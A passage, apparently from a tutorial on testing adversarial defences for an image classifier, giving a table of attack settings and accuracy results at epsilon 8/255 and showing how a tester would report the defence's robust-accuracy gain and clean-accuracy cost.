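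| Loss | Cross-entropy with the true label |
| Last or best image | Best: any image that fooled the model at any step counts |
| Number of test images | All 10,000 |
| Clean accuracy | 83.1% defended, 94.0% undefended |
| Accuracy against k, first run on the defended model | 76.4% after 1 step, 47.6% after 10, 46.2% after 20, 45.8% after 50, 45.7% after 100 |
| Accuracy after all five runs | 45.0% defended, 0.0% undefended |
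| Accuracy under FGSM | 52.4% defended, 18.0% undefended |

In this example, the last 50 steps of the first run produced only 10 new errors, and the four restarts produced 70 more. FGSM caused no errors in the defended model beyond those from the five runs, so accuracy under the worst case for each image is also 45.0%. The tester could then write, "At an epsilon of 8/255, the defence adds at most 45.0 points of robust accuracy, with a sampling margin of one point either way, and lowers clean accuracy by 10.9 points."
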